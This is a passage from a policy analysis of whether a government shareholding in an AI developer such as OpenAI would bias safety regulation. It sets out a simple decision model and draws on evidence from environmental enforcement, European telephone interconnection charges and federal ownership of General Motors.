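The entry for U.S. Steel relies on the opinion of a lawyer whom S&P Global interviewed soon after the deal. If the lawyer was right, the government has considerable power over U.S. Steel but no direct financial interest in it. Its financial interest in Intel is large, and it has little power there. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is now seeking, a 10 percent rise or fall in the company's value would move the value of a 5 percent federal stake by $6.25 billion, whether or not the shares carried votes.

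The main argument for extending separation to minority stakes is that a regulator can favor a company without any influence over its board. If Commerce owned non-voting shares in OpenAI, it could make them more valuable by clearing OpenAI's models quickly and holding up a competitor's. CSIS identified this kind of conflict at Intel, where Commerce invests in one chipmaker while applying export controls to the whole industry. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raised the same concern about OpenAI. Intel warned investors that the federal stake, together with the government's power over the laws that affect the company, could discourage other firms from doing strategic deals with it.

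Defenders of passive stakes can argue that a shareholder with no board seat and no free vote cannot direct the company. CSIS partly agrees, saying Intel's terms ease some critics' fears of undue influence. This argument addresses the risk that officials will use a shareholding to make a company serve their policy goals. It does much less to address favoritism, because a regulator that wanted to help its own investment would use its licensing powers, which voting agreements don't limit.

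A broader rule would still need a limit, because public pension funds own small stakes in thousands of companies and a government could not keep its regulators away from all of them. One reasonable limit would be to cover only shares that a department holds directly in a company it regulates, whatever their size or voting rights. Governments could adopt this without waiting for the OECD, whose definitions apply only to its own guidelines. The rule would cover Commerce's shares in Intel and any it acquired in OpenAI, but not shares held by pension funds whose managers make their own decisions.

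## Why holding shares can bias a regulator

A rule that covers small, non-voting stakes makes sense only if a financial interest alone can change how an agency regulates. Critics of a federal stake in OpenAI expect that it would. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge warned in a NOTUS article that the government could be "less willing to impose, or enforce, safety rules" for fear of devaluing its own investment.

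### What makes a conflict institutional

An institutional conflict of interest exists when a public body's duty competes with another interest of the same government, even if no official gains personally. An AI regulator's duty is to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and the competing interest is the value of the government's shares. The conflict begins when the government acquires the shares, even if every later decision is sound.

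A regulator that favors a company in the government's portfolio leaves no trail like that of a bribe, in which an official takes something of value in return for a decision. Both parties to a bribe know about the exchange, and investigators can look for the payment.

American law also restricts officials who own shares themselves. Under 18 U.S.C. 208, a criminal statute, an executive branch official may not work personally and substantially on a particular matter that would affect the official's own finances. The statute also covers the financial interests of the official's spouse, minor children and business partners, and of any organization the official serves as a director or employee. An official who owned OpenAI stock would normally have to sell it or obtain a waiver before reviewing an OpenAI model, or else step aside from the review. A Commerce official who sat on OpenAI's board would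 generally face the same restriction.

The statute does not mention the government's own investments. Nobody could sensibly read "organization" to include the United States itself, since every federal employee would then have to stay out of every decision about federal money. Stepping aside would not help much either, because if one Commerce official withdrew from a case over the department's shares, the replacement would work for the same owner.

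The problem most similar to an institutional conflict is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, traced capture to unequal information. A regulator usually knows more about a company than Congress or the voters do, so the company has a reason to influence which facts the regulator passes on, for example by hinting at a future job.

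An institutional conflict can bias a regulator without any action by the company, and it may be harder to correct than capture. In Tirole's account of capture, the regulator hides information from its political superiors, so they have a reason to catch it. When the government owns the shares, those superiors may welcome a lenient decision as much as the company does.

### When a stake would change the decision

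Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to delay the release of an AI model for more safety testing. Let H be the harm that the delay can be expected to avoid, in dollars. Let C be the total cost of the delay to society, including the benefits that customers lose while they wait. A neutral regulator delays the release when

H > C

Now suppose the state owns a share s of the developer, and the delay would reduce the company's market value by L. The state's holding would lose s × L. A regulator that also wants to protect the holding delays the release only when

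H > C + λsL

Lambda (λ) is the weight the regulator gives to the shares. If λ is 0, the regulator ignores them and acts neutrally. If λ is 1, a dollar lost on the shares counts as much as a dollar of harm to the public.

C already includes any part of the company's loss that is a loss to society, whoever owns the shares. Adding λsL to protect the taxpayers' investment therefore counts some of that loss twice. The company's loss may also be much larger than society's, because some of the customers it loses will buy from its rivals.

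If a delay took 4 percent off OpenAI's mid-2026 value of $852 billion, the company's value would fall by $34.1 billion. A state holding 5 percent of the shares would lose $1.7 billion, and one holding 50 percent, as in the Sanders bill, would lose $17 billion. The 4 percent is an assumption, and *The Shareholder's Brake*, from the investor newsletter scenarica, assumes a 10 percent fall for a six-month delay. The last row of the table uses OpenAI's newer valuation of $1.25 trillion.

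| Company value | Assumed fall | Company's loss (L) | State's loss with 5% | State's loss with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $852 billion | 4% | $34.1 billion | $1.7 billion | $17 billion |
| $852 billion | 10% | $85.2 billion | $4.3 billion | $42.6 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | 4% | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $25 billion |

Suppose delaying a model's release would avoid $11 billion of expected harm and cost society $10 billion. A neutral regulator would order the delay. Now suppose the state owns 5 percent of the company, which is worth $852 billion and would lose 4 percent of its value if the model were delayed. If the regulator gave the state's loss full weight (a λ of 1), it would require more than $11.7 billion of avoided harm, so it would allow the release. With a λ of 0.5, the threshold would be about $10.9 billion, and the regulator would still order the delay. With a 50 percent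 stake and a λ of 1, the threshold would be $27 billion.

The stake therefore matters only in close cases, where the net benefit of a delay is positive but no more than λsL. A regulator would still stop a model that was obviously dangerous. In a hypothetical set of 20 reviews, a neutral regulator would order a delay every time, and the net benefit of delaying is spread evenly between zero and $20 billion. With a λ of 1 and the same $34.1 billion loss to the company, a 5 percent stake would reverse about two of the 20 decisions and a 50 percent stake about 17.

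With frontier models, even close cases could involve very large harms. Cutting the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.17 percentage points reduces expected harm by $1.7 billion, the same amount as the state's loss on a 5 percent stake. A regulator with a λ of 1 could accept those extra 0.17 points of risk to protect the shares.

Bias would more likely enter through the estimate of H, since no regulator would write λ into a decision and estimating H requires guesses about how people might misuse a model and how often they would succeed. In the example above, an official who estimated the harm 10 percent too low would get $9.9 billion, just under the $10 billion cost, and approve the release.

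The loss L could also be a gain. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If investors reacted the same way to a government delay, a federal stake would give the regulator a reason to delay too readily. But Anthropic chose this delay itself, and it was delaying training, not a finished product. Rumors that the company had found ways to defeat encryption were also circulating that weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Investors would probably be less pleased by an order delaying a product they expected to earn money soon.

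The formula does not give the size of λ, which has to be estimated from evidence in other industries. The White House's praise for the gain on its Intel shares suggests that officials do not ignore such holdings. But a $1.7 billion loss comes to about $5 per American, which few voters would notice. Under the Sanders bill, the $17 billion loss would be about $50 per American, but the annual payment would fall by only about $2.50 because the fund could pay out only 5 percent of its average value a year. Voters might react more strongly to a headline about the public losing billions than to the change in their own payment.

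### Taxes already give the state an interest

The federal government taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, so it already gains when OpenAI does well. A company's market value depends on the after-tax profits investors expect. If the whole $34.1 billion fall in value came from lost taxable profit, OpenAI would lose $43.1 billion before tax ($34.1 billion divided by 0.79), and the Treasury would lose 21 percent of that, about $9.1 billion.

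The $9.1 billion tax loss is more than five times the $1.7 billion loss on a 5 percent shareholding. The state would have to own about 27 percent of the company before it lost more as a shareholder than as a tax collector. An opponent of strict separation can ask why another $1.7 billion would stop the government from regulating OpenAI when a $9.1 billion interest in the company's success has not.

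One answer is that the government can recover much of the tax from other companies. If OpenAI's release is late, some of its customers will pay Anthropic or Google instead, and those companies will owe tax on any extra profit. If rivals gained four-fifths of the profit OpenAI lost, the net tax loss would fall to about $1.8 billion, roughly the same as the loss on the shares. Rivals' gains would not offset the loss on shares in OpenAI alone, though they might if the government held stakes in several developers.

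The state also waits longer for tax revenue, because many AI developers do not yet make a profit and American companies can use past losses to reduce later tax bills. By contrast, a share price can fall on the day a regulator announces a delay.

The most important difference between owning a company's shares and taxing it is that a department that owned OpenAI shares would have staff who followed the shares' value and might have to explain a fall to Congress. No agency has the job of protecting one company's share price to preserve tax revenue. The Internal Revenue Service collects from every company, has no say over model releases, and does not warn the Commerce Department that delaying a release will reduce OpenAI's future tax payments.

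In the formula, the tax interest is large, but its λ is probably close to zero. An interest of $1.7 billion with a λ of 0.5 adds $850 million to the threshold, while one of $9.1 billion with a λ of 0.01 adds only $91 million. Who manages the shares may therefore matter as much as how many there are. If an outside fund with no connection to the regulator held the 5 percent stake, the λ on that stake might be nearly as low as that of the tax interest.

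Scenarica goes further, arguing that a state which taxes AI companies can still refuse a release, while one that owns them gradually stops wanting to. This contrast is too sharp, because a taxing state also loses money when it refuses a release, as the $9.1 billion figure shows. The better argument for a tax on the whole industry is that it would not reward the government for favoring one developer. The newsletter says Anthropic has proposed such a tax to fund a public dividend.

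### Solvency rules and safety rules

Regulating a frontier AI developer for safety sometimes means stopping it from selling its best product, which can conflict with the state's interest as a shareholder. Governments have also owned banks while supervising them, but those roles tend to conflict less, because much of banking supervision aims to keep banks able to pay what they owe, and a long-term owner usually wants that too. Scenarica makes the same point about carmakers and oil fields, where in its view the regulator and the shareholder both want a healthy business.

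The newsletter's example is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI initially released to only about 20 vetted partners because the model had crossed the company's own high-risk threshold for cyber capabilities. An executive order of June 2, 2026, let the government preview frontier models for up to 30 days before launch. OpenAI said it did not want such restrictions to become the norm. A federal shareholder would have had the same commercial reason as OpenAI to want an early release.

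The contrast depends on who bears the harm. If a bank fails, a state that owns shares in it loses its investment and, if it also guarantees deposits, has to repay the customers. Caution therefore protects the state's money. If criminals use an AI model to break into hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear most of the damage. The victims may never learn which model the criminals used, and even if they did, a court might not hold the developer liable.

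After a disaster, the developer could still lose customers and face lawsuits and new restrictions, so L in the formula should be the company's loss from the delay minus any loss the delay prevents. Suppose the delay that loses OpenAI $34.1 billion also saves it an expected $20 billion in later costs. The net loss would be $14.1 billion, and the state's 5 percent share of it would be only $0.7 billion. If the company had to pay for all the harm it caused, a patient owner would have good reason to want safe models. The state's interests as owner and as regulator conflict most when most of the harm falls on people outside the company.

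The state's roles as owner and regulator can conflict in both banking and AI, and the difference is one of degree. Bank supervisors can stop a bank from paying dividends or force it to issue new shares that dilute existing owners, and shareholders often resist both. A government may also want its own bank to lend generously to favored industries, against a supervisor's advice. Some AI safety rules, meanwhile, suit an owner well. Rules against the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, protect the company's most valuable asset. Safety rules plausibly divide the owner from the regulator more often than solvency rules do, but this claim applies best to decisions about whether and when to release a model.

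### Officials with two missions

A shareholding can also change what officials focus on. Tirole notes that governments seldom pay officials by results, because many public goals are hard to measure. Officials work largely for their reputations, which affect their promotions and later jobs, so they have a reason to concentrate on whatever other people use to judge them.

In a simple version of his model, an official's result on a task equals talent multiplied by effort, and people's expectations about effort are self-fulfilling. If everyone expects the official to neglect a task, they learn nothing about the official's talent from a poor result, so working on the task earns no credit and the official neglects it. If everyone expects effort, they can infer talent from good results, and the official works hard.

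An official with two tasks may end up giving all their attention to either one. Tirole also finds an outcome in which the official divides effort between them, but in his example even a slight personal preference for one task is enough to upset it. He quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson on agencies that give "perfunctory attention, if any at all" to tasks outside their main mission. One of Wilson's examples is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company whose engineers think harder about generating power efficiently than about protecting the environment.

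A department might have to protect the public from dangerous models while also managing shares in a company that makes them. Officials and the people who judge them might easily focus on the share price, because anyone can look it up if the company is listed, while few people will notice an attack that the department prevented by delaying a model. Tirole's model does not imply that this must happen, though. Clear laws, strong leaders and professional norms can all keep attention on a particular mission. For example, safety engineers who want other safety engineers to respect them would have a reason to care more about safety tests than about the shares.

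Having two missions can also make officials work less hard. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The economics of career concerns, part II*, found that pursuing several missions weakens officials' incentives, and that the problem is worse when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning outsiders are unsure which ones an agency is pursuing. If the Commerce Department approved an OpenAI model while owning OpenAI shares, outsiders could not tell whether to judge the approval as safety work or as portfolio management, so the department would get less credit for a good safety decision and less blame for a bad one. In their analysis, officials who specialize have stronger incentives.

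This argument supports separation even if every official is honest. But it applies to bureaucracies in general, not specifically to those that hold shares. An agency responsible for both AI safety and AI exports would have the same problem.

### The theory of divided agencies

If one agency with two missions does both badly, a government can give each mission to its own agency. Economists have asked when this helps, and their answers depend on which failings they assume officials have.

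Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, assumed that regulators might make secret deals with the company they oversee. A government can deter these deals by making honesty worth more to a regulator than anything the company would offer, but this is expensive. Laffont and Martimort found that dividing regulatory tasks among several regulators can limit the harm each one can do with its discretion. Under some conditions, competition among the regulators also makes the deals cheaper to prevent.

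This result supports separation only indirectly. A state that openly owns shares has not made a secret deal, and Laffont and Martimort considered dividing one regulator's work, not separating regulation from ownership. But a department with both roles would have more to trade with a company than a regulator alone. It could, for example, offer a quick approval in return for a favor to the state as shareholder. Dividing the roles would leave each body with less to trade.

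Tirole offers a different reason, which applies even to honest officials. When a state company starts a large project, its managers can keep the early costs down if they make an effort. Once the early money is spent, the government has to decide whether to pay, say, another $10 billion to finish. If finishing would bring $12 billion in benefits, a government that cares about everyone's welfare will pay, even if the early costs ran over budget. The managers know this, so they have little reason to control costs.

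Tirole proposes letting a finance ministry take over the decision if costs run over. Suppose 70 percent of the benefits come in as money. The finance ministry counts only the money, so it compares $8.4 billion in benefits with $10 billion in costs and stops the project. The managers expect this and work harder to avoid an overrun. The government gets a better result by giving the decision to a ministry that deliberately ignores part of the public interest.

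A government's shares in an AI developer could weaken the developer's incentive to build safeguards. By the time a regulator tests the model, the developer has already spent the training money, and a government that owns shares has a further reason to approve the release. A safety agency that ignored the government's shares would be more likely to refuse, and a developer that expected a refusal would build the safeguards earlier.

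Such an agency could also be too strict. If it counted only H, it would delay any model for the smallest reduction in harm. Tirole has the same concern about a finance ministry that cares only about money, but notes that the French one is also responsible for keeping consumer prices low, which makes it less severe. An AI regulator's mandate would have to include the cost of delay to society, C, and leave out only the state's holding, λsL.

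Tirole also shows that two bodies with opposing missions can gather better evidence than one. Suppose an official gets credit only when a decision goes clearly one way, and has a 60 percent chance of finding good evidence for each side they investigate. Investigating one side gives a 60 percent chance of a clear result. Investigating both lowers that to 48 percent, because there is a 36 percent chance of finding evidence for each side, which cancels out. The second investigation also takes more work, so the official skips it. Two officials who each argue for one side, as opposing lawyers do in court, would between them investigate both sides.

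By this reasoning, one body could argue publicly for releasing a model quickly and another could argue against it. Tirole acknowledges a drawback: an advocate has no reason to reveal evidence that helps the other side. The officials responsible for the shares might keep quiet about a flaw they had learned of in the boardroom, and the safety agency might play down tests showing that a model was harmless.

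Having several regulators can also make the economy less efficient. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, compared a company that answered to two regulators with one that answered to a single regulator. With two, the company kept less of the extra profit it could earn from knowing more than its regulators, but the economy used resources less efficiently. He attributed the choice of several regulators to governments' difficulty in committing themselves in advance. An AI developer that needed two approvals might release fewer useful models, even if neither agency made a mistake.

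Tirole adds in a footnote that his argument for ministries with opposing goals requires the finance ministry to have some independence from the prime minister. A prime minister who weighed all the goals together and routinely took over the ministries' decisions would bring back the single decision-maker that dividing the goals was meant to replace. Two ministries that settled their differences privately, without requiring anything of the company, might also do no better than one. An American president could overrule both the Commerce Department and any new department that held the shares.

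## How regulators have treated companies their own government owns

Researchers have to infer how much weight regulators give to the state's shares from the regulators' decisions, so they compare how regulators treat publicly and privately owned companies in the same line of business. The results depend heavily on whether the publicly owned companies belong to the same government that regulates them.

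### Pollution and drinking water in the United States

Federal environmental law applies to public power plants, hospitals and water utilities as well as private ones. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, used Environmental Protection Agency records to test whether public facilities break these laws more often than private ones and whether regulators punish them less when they do.

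The study of air pollution covered about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals between 2000 and 2011. Governments owned 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. The study of drinking water covered 4,277 utilities between 2010 and 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people, and governments owned 89 percent of them. Public and private hospitals do much the same work, so the type of business is unlikely to explain a difference between them. The statistical model also controlled for a facility's size, its past violations, the income and racial makeup of the surrounding county, the state and the year.

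| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules in a given year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Being a "high-priority" air violator | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking water monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
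| A fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a water violation | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The violation figures show how the facilities behaved, and the penalty figures show how regulators treated them. Of the gaps in penalties, only the one in air pollution fines is too large to attribute to chance. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the drinking water result still counts because their data include almost every utility of that size. But even complete records would not remove the randomness in who gets punished. Chance alone would produce a drinking water gap this large 18 percent of the time, so that result is weak.

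A bigger problem for anyone worried about shareholdings is that the regulator and the owner were usually different governments. Local governments owned 87 percent of the public power plants and 95 percent of the public water utilities. The EPA sets the standards and state agencies do much of the day-to-day enforcement, so a state official who spares a city's power plant a fine is not protecting a state investment.

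Konisky and Teodoro argue that regulators are lenient toward government-owned companies because penalizing them is politically difficult. A city that is fined can complain to legislators, who may overturn the penalty. The residents whom the regulator is supposed to protect pay the fine, and no regulator can credibly threaten to close a town's only water supply. Regulators may also see the managers as fellow public servants. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company, lost a series of court cases over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam and then got an exemption from Congress.

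This explanation doesn't involve profit, so although the study is good evidence that regulators can go easy on public bodies, we can learn little from it about λ, the weight on the state's shares. A sample of federally owned facilities would be a better test of λ, but it would include only 15 power plants, 49 hospitals and 73 water utilities. When Konisky and Teodoro split their results by level of government, the findings on enforcement were mixed, probably because some of the groups were small.

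### What rivals paid to use Europe's telephone networks

The telephone industry is a better test, because in the late 1990s many European governments both owned the old national telephone company and ran the agency that regulated it. *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006) examines whether this dual role raised the price that new competitors had to pay.

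When a new telephone company's customer called someone on the incumbent's network, the new company paid the incumbent an interconnection charge for each minute of the call. An economist whom Edwards and Waverman cite estimated that half of a new company's revenue might at first go to the incumbent, so changing the charge by a few percent could turn a profit into a loss. The companies negotiated the charge, but national regulators could change it. A government that owned the incumbent gained from a high charge, which brought in revenue and held back competitors.

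Edwards and Waverman collected 101 observations of the charges for local calls in the 15 countries of the European Union from 1997 to 2003. The state's share of the telephone company ranged from 0 to 100 percent and averaged 41 percent. They also scored each regulator's formal independence from the government on a scale of 0 to 12, and the average was about 6.5. A regulator scored higher if, for example, its heads served fixed terms, it had several members instead of one, or it was funded by industry fees instead of the government's budget.

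European law required the charges to reflect costs, but they bore little relation to population density, which largely determines what a telephone network costs to run. Ownership and independence explained them better. In the version of the model that Edwards and Waverman preferred among their simpler estimates, a state's ownership changed the charge, in eurocents a minute, by

s × (1.757 − 0.199 × I)

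Here s is the state's share of the company, from 0 to 1, and I is the regulator's independence score. At the average score, a wholly state-owned company received about 0.46 eurocents a minute more than a private one would have, a large difference when the average charge over the whole period was 1.07 eurocents. Each extra point of independence reduced the advantage by 0.2 eurocents, so a score two points above average would nearly have eliminated it.

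A more independent regulator made no measurable difference to the charge where the state owned no shares in the incumbent. This is consistent with regulators having been under pressure to protect the state's investment. If independent regulators were simply more competent, they should have set lower charges for private incumbents too.

Some unmeasured feature of a country might affect both its regulator's independence and its telephone charges. To deal with this, Edwards and Waverman also estimated the model using only whether a regulator's score fell in the bottom, middle or top third. In that version, the advantage of a wholly state-owned company was slightly smaller, at 0.38 eurocents, and one extra point of independence almost removed it.

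These countries had already formally separated the two roles. European law required every government that kept its telephone company to make the regulator legally distinct from the company and to keep control of the company separate from regulation. It did not require the regulator to be independent of ministers, and some governments kept considerable influence over it. State ownership still raised the charges, which suggests that separating the two roles does not remove the bias if the same ministers can influence both.

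The study's 101 observations contain less information than they appear to, because they come from only fifteen countries and a country's charge in one year is often close to its charge the year before. When Edwards and Waverman used only the data from 1997 and 2003, they found effects of similar size but with less certainty. Most of the evidence on ownership also comes from comparing one country with another. Countries that kept their telephone companies may have been less friendly to competition in general, which could explain part of the higher charges.

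The simple averages support the model's result, but less strongly. In 2003 the five countries with no state shareholding charged an average of 0.59 eurocents, and the ten with a state shareholding averaged 0.77. Much of that gap comes from Finland, which had by far the highest charge. Without Finland, the average for countries with a state shareholding falls to 0.69.

The independence score is also flawed because it counts formal rules but not informal practice. Britain scored slightly below average, although most industry experts considered its telephone regulator the most independent in Europe. Edwards and Waverman suspect that countries with weak traditions of independence wrote stronger rules to compensate. If so, the simpler estimates probably understate how much the rules help.

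An earlier study by Bauer, which looked at the same 15 countries in a single year, also found higher charges where the state owned more of the company. It found no benefit from independent regulators, but 15 observations are too few to rule one out.

More recently, Mountain (2019) compared government-owned and private electricity distributors in Australia, which run the local power lines, and found that their regulated asset values and prices differed significantly with ownership. Asset values matter because regulators commonly let such companies earn a return on them. As in the American environmental data, the owner and the regulator usually belong to different governments, since Australian states own the public distributors and a national agency regulates most of them. The pattern does not by itself demonstrate favoritism, because differences in what the companies built could also produce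 it.

### General Motors under federal ownership

The U.S. government has also owned most of a large company that it regulated for safety. It rescued General Motors (GM) in 2009 and ended up with about 60 percent of the shares. The Treasury provided roughly $50.2 billion, sold its last shares in December 2013 and lost $10.5 billion overall, according to Boekestein (2026).

The government had a strong financial reason to want GM to succeed. *GM Stake Compromises Obama*, a 2010 opinion piece from the libertarian Cato Institute, calculated that GM would have to be worth at least $83 billion for taxpayers to break even. GM's market value had never exceeded $60 billion.

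The Treasury held the shares, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Transportation Department, regulated the cars' safety. Both departments answered to the same president. An AI arrangement would look similar if the Treasury held shares in OpenAI while the Commerce Department decided on model releases.

Critics have accused the government of being too lenient with GM over a deadly ignition switch and too harsh with its rival Toyota.

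### The ignition switch

In some small GM cars, a light knock could turn the ignition switch out of the "run" position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million in the United States. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

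GM's recall came two months after the Treasury sold its last shares in the company. *GM Sure Recalled a Lot of Cars* (2014), a conservative commentary in The Federalist, treated the timing as suspicious. Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014) reported that a critic of the bailout had asked Congress to investigate whether federal ownership affected the response.

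*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, gives the best account of what the regulator did. The table shows the audit's findings alongside the government's shareholding at the time.

| Date | What NHTSA did | Federal stake in GM |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | Declined to investigate air bag failures in two GM models, despite a proposal that cited 4 deaths and 29 crashes | None |
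| 2008 | Lost the employee who was monitoring the problem and did not assign anyone else | None |
| February 2010 | Two employees read a new crash investigation, and neither reported the results | Majority |
| 2010 | An employee suggested reopening the 2007 proposal, then dropped the idea because the rate of complaints was falling | Majority until November |
| 2012–2013 | Read only 1 of 13 possibly relevant reports from GM, because its software could not open a new file format | Minority |

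NHTSA made its most important mistake in 2007, more than a year before the rescue, so federal ownership cannot explain it. The agency already had a state trooper's report that identified the switch as a possible reason the air bags had failed in a fatal crash, but the employees who read it missed the connection. Federal ownership could in principle explain why nobody corrected the mistake later, but the auditors found more ordinary causes, including poor training, unreliable data and little supervision. Some employees who screened air bag complaints had no training in air bags.

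NHTSA was also lax with other companies, which makes it a weak regulator but not necessarily one biased toward a company the government owned. It learned in 2004 that a large maker of recreational vehicles was not reporting deaths and injuries, and took no action for almost ten years. Another manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims, and the agency did nothing until the company admitted the omission.

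One figure in the audit does suggest that GM's cars received less attention than others. From 2013 until the recall, the one NHTSA employee who first screened complaints passed on only 27 of 926 about the affected models for closer review, or 3 percent, compared with a usual rate of about 10 percent. But this employee spent seconds on each complaint and normally gave engine problems a low priority, and many owners would have described a faulty ignition switch as an engine that stalled.

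*Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014), which summarizes an investigation by the Republican majority of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, blames poor information sharing, a lack of accountability and a failure to keep up with the industry. It does not mention the Treasury's shares in GM, even though House Republicans had a political reason to find that the bailout had corrupted the regulator.

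Neither review rules out favoritism. The auditors examined procedures and did not test whether NHTSA treated GM differently from companies the government didn't own. The agency also kept poor records. In 2013 it decided against 32 of 56 proposed investigations of cars and light trucks, and it documented no justification for 18 of the 32. If an official had dropped a GM case to protect the Treasury, the files might well not show it.

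The timing would have given such an official a motive. A defect investigation that ends in a recall usually takes more than a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall*. If NHTSA had opened one in early 2010, it would probably still have been open that November, when the Treasury sold a large part of its GM shares to the public. There is no evidence that anyone at the agency thought about this.

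### Toyota and the Chevrolet Volt

In early 2010, when the US government owned 60 percent of GM, GM's competitor Toyota was recalling millions of cars because some had accelerated unexpectedly. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood, whose department regulates car safety, told a congressional hearing that anyone with a recalled Toyota should "stop driving it" and take it to a dealer, as quoted in International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Conflicts Inherent in State-Ownership of Industry* (2010). He withdrew the remark the same day. The department was also considering fines, and Future of Capitalism's *Obama and Toyota* (2010) asked how anyone could know whether it was protecting drivers or the government's stake in GM.

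In a Rasmussen poll reported in The Truth About Cars' *Poll*, 48 percent of Americans thought the government's stakes in GM and Chrysler gave it a conflict of interest in regulating their competitors. Only 25 percent thought officials had criticized Toyota to help GM, while 38 percent disagreed and the rest were unsure. Many people evidently saw a conflict without believing it had changed anyone's behavior.

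The limited evidence on Toyota mostly contradicts the accusation. The inspector general reported in 2011 that NHTSA had followed its established procedures in investigating unexpected acceleration in cars from Toyota and other makers. Some critics thought the agency had been too soft. Brookings' *Capture by Main Street* suggested that Toyota itself might have captured the regulator, noting that both had blamed floor mats despite evidence that the mats were rarely responsible.

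The handling of the Chevrolet Volt, then GM's new electric car, is stronger evidence of favoritism. In 2011 a Volt caught fire after an NHTSA crash test. The agency and GM investigated the fire together for five months without telling the public, according to Safety Research & Strategies, a firm that studies vehicle safety. When NHTSA announced a formal investigation, it also praised the potential of electric vehicles to save fuel and create jobs. At a U.S. House hearing in January 2012, lawmakers asked how much a conflict of interest had influenced the government's handling of the car.

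The government's shares were only one possible source of that conflict. The administration also wanted Americans to buy electric cars and offered a $7,500 tax credit on the Volt and similar cars, so it might have treated a fire in a Ford or a Nissan just as delicately. A regulator can protect a company to advance a policy as well as to protect a financial return, and the OECD's rule has covered policy-making too since 2024.

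### A test of favoritism at NHTSA

Researchers could test the accusations about GM statistically by comparing how often NHTSA investigated GM's cars before, during and after federal ownership with how often it investigated cars from companies the government never owned, such as Ford and Honda, over the same periods. If, for a given number and severity of complaints, the agency became less likely to investigate GM in 2009 but no less likely to investigate the others, ownership would be a plausible cause.

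Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the agency favored GM, although the data exist. Damavandi and Astvansh (2024) assembled a dataset of the agency's defect investigations to study how it makes decisions.

Such a test might not settle the question anyway, because the numbers are small. Suppose NHTSA considered 10 proposals a year about GM's cars, or 50 over five years of government ownership, and normally investigated 43 percent of them, the rate for all companies in 2013. If favoritism cut the rate to 33 percent, it would have opened about five fewer investigations than it should have. A difference that small could easily arise by chance, so the test would probably miss it, although any of the five might have concerned a fatal defect.

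### From majority ownership to 5 percent

Governments wholly or largely owned most of the companies and facilities in these studies. The proposed federal stake in OpenAI is 5 percent, and only the telephone study allows even a rough estimate for a stake of that size. The table applies that study's formula to three levels of regulatory independence and shows the extra charge to rivals in eurocents a minute.

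| Regulator's independence score | State owns 100% | State owns 50% | State owns 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (the lowest, Austria in 1998) | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 6.5 (average) | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 8.5 (Ireland in 2003) | 0.07 | 0.03 | Less than 0.01 |

A 5 percent stake would raise the charge by about 2 percent of its usual level with an average regulator and by about 7 percent with the least independent one. By these figures, a small stake produces a small bias, and a government could reduce it further by making the regulator more independent.

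But the formula assumes that the effect grows in a straight line with the state's share, and there is little data to test this for small stakes. Italy was the only country with a stake of around 5 percent in either 1998 or 2003. It also had the highest independence score in 2003, so its low charge that year doesn't show how a small stake affects charges when the regulator is weak. The next smallest stakes in 2003 were about 19 percent, in Finland and the Netherlands.

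It is also unclear whether bias depends on the percentage a government owns or on the money at stake. The telephone study measured only the percentage, while the formula λsL depends on the money. Five percent of OpenAI might now be worth $62.5 billion, which is more than the Treasury spent on GM, though less after adjusting for inflation. A stake of that size would be comparable to the GM rescue in money, but closer in percentage to Italy's last few shares in its telephone company.

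The government might still care less about its OpenAI shares than it did about its GM shares. It bought the GM shares with public money and was criticized for years for the loss. If OpenAI gave the government shares for free, the Treasury would have nothing to recover, and a fall in their value would be less embarrassing. But officials who celebrated the gain on Intel could find a large fall in OpenAI's shares hard to ignore.

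The American environmental findings apply least to AI companies. When a regulator fines a city's power plant, the public pays, which is one reason to be lenient. If the government fined OpenAI $1 billion while owning 5 percent of it, the Treasury would collect $1 billion and its stake would lose only about $50 million in value. OpenAI could lobby against a fine, as a city might, but it can already do that without a federal shareholder.

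The evidence on regulatory independence is the least reassuring for AI. The Commerce Department has a single head, whom the president can dismiss at any time, and it depends on Congress for funding. European telephone regulators lost points on the independence scale for each of these features. Reviewing an AI model also leaves officials much more room for judgment than reviewing a telephone charge, which they can compare with the charge in a neighboring country.

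## Equal treatment of the owned company and its rivals

When a regulator protects the state's shares, it often harms a competitor. In Edwards and Waverman's telephone study, new companies paid more to connect calls where the state owned the old monopoly. Favoring the state's company in this way violates the principle of competitive neutrality, which holds that no company should gain or lose an advantage in the market because the state owns it.

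Separating ownership from regulation determines which officials make a decision, while competitive neutrality concerns how that decision treats the companies, so a government can achieve either without the other. A department that held shares in OpenAI might still treat every developer alike, and an independent regulator might have to enforce a law that exempts the state's own company.

### What the OECD means by neutrality

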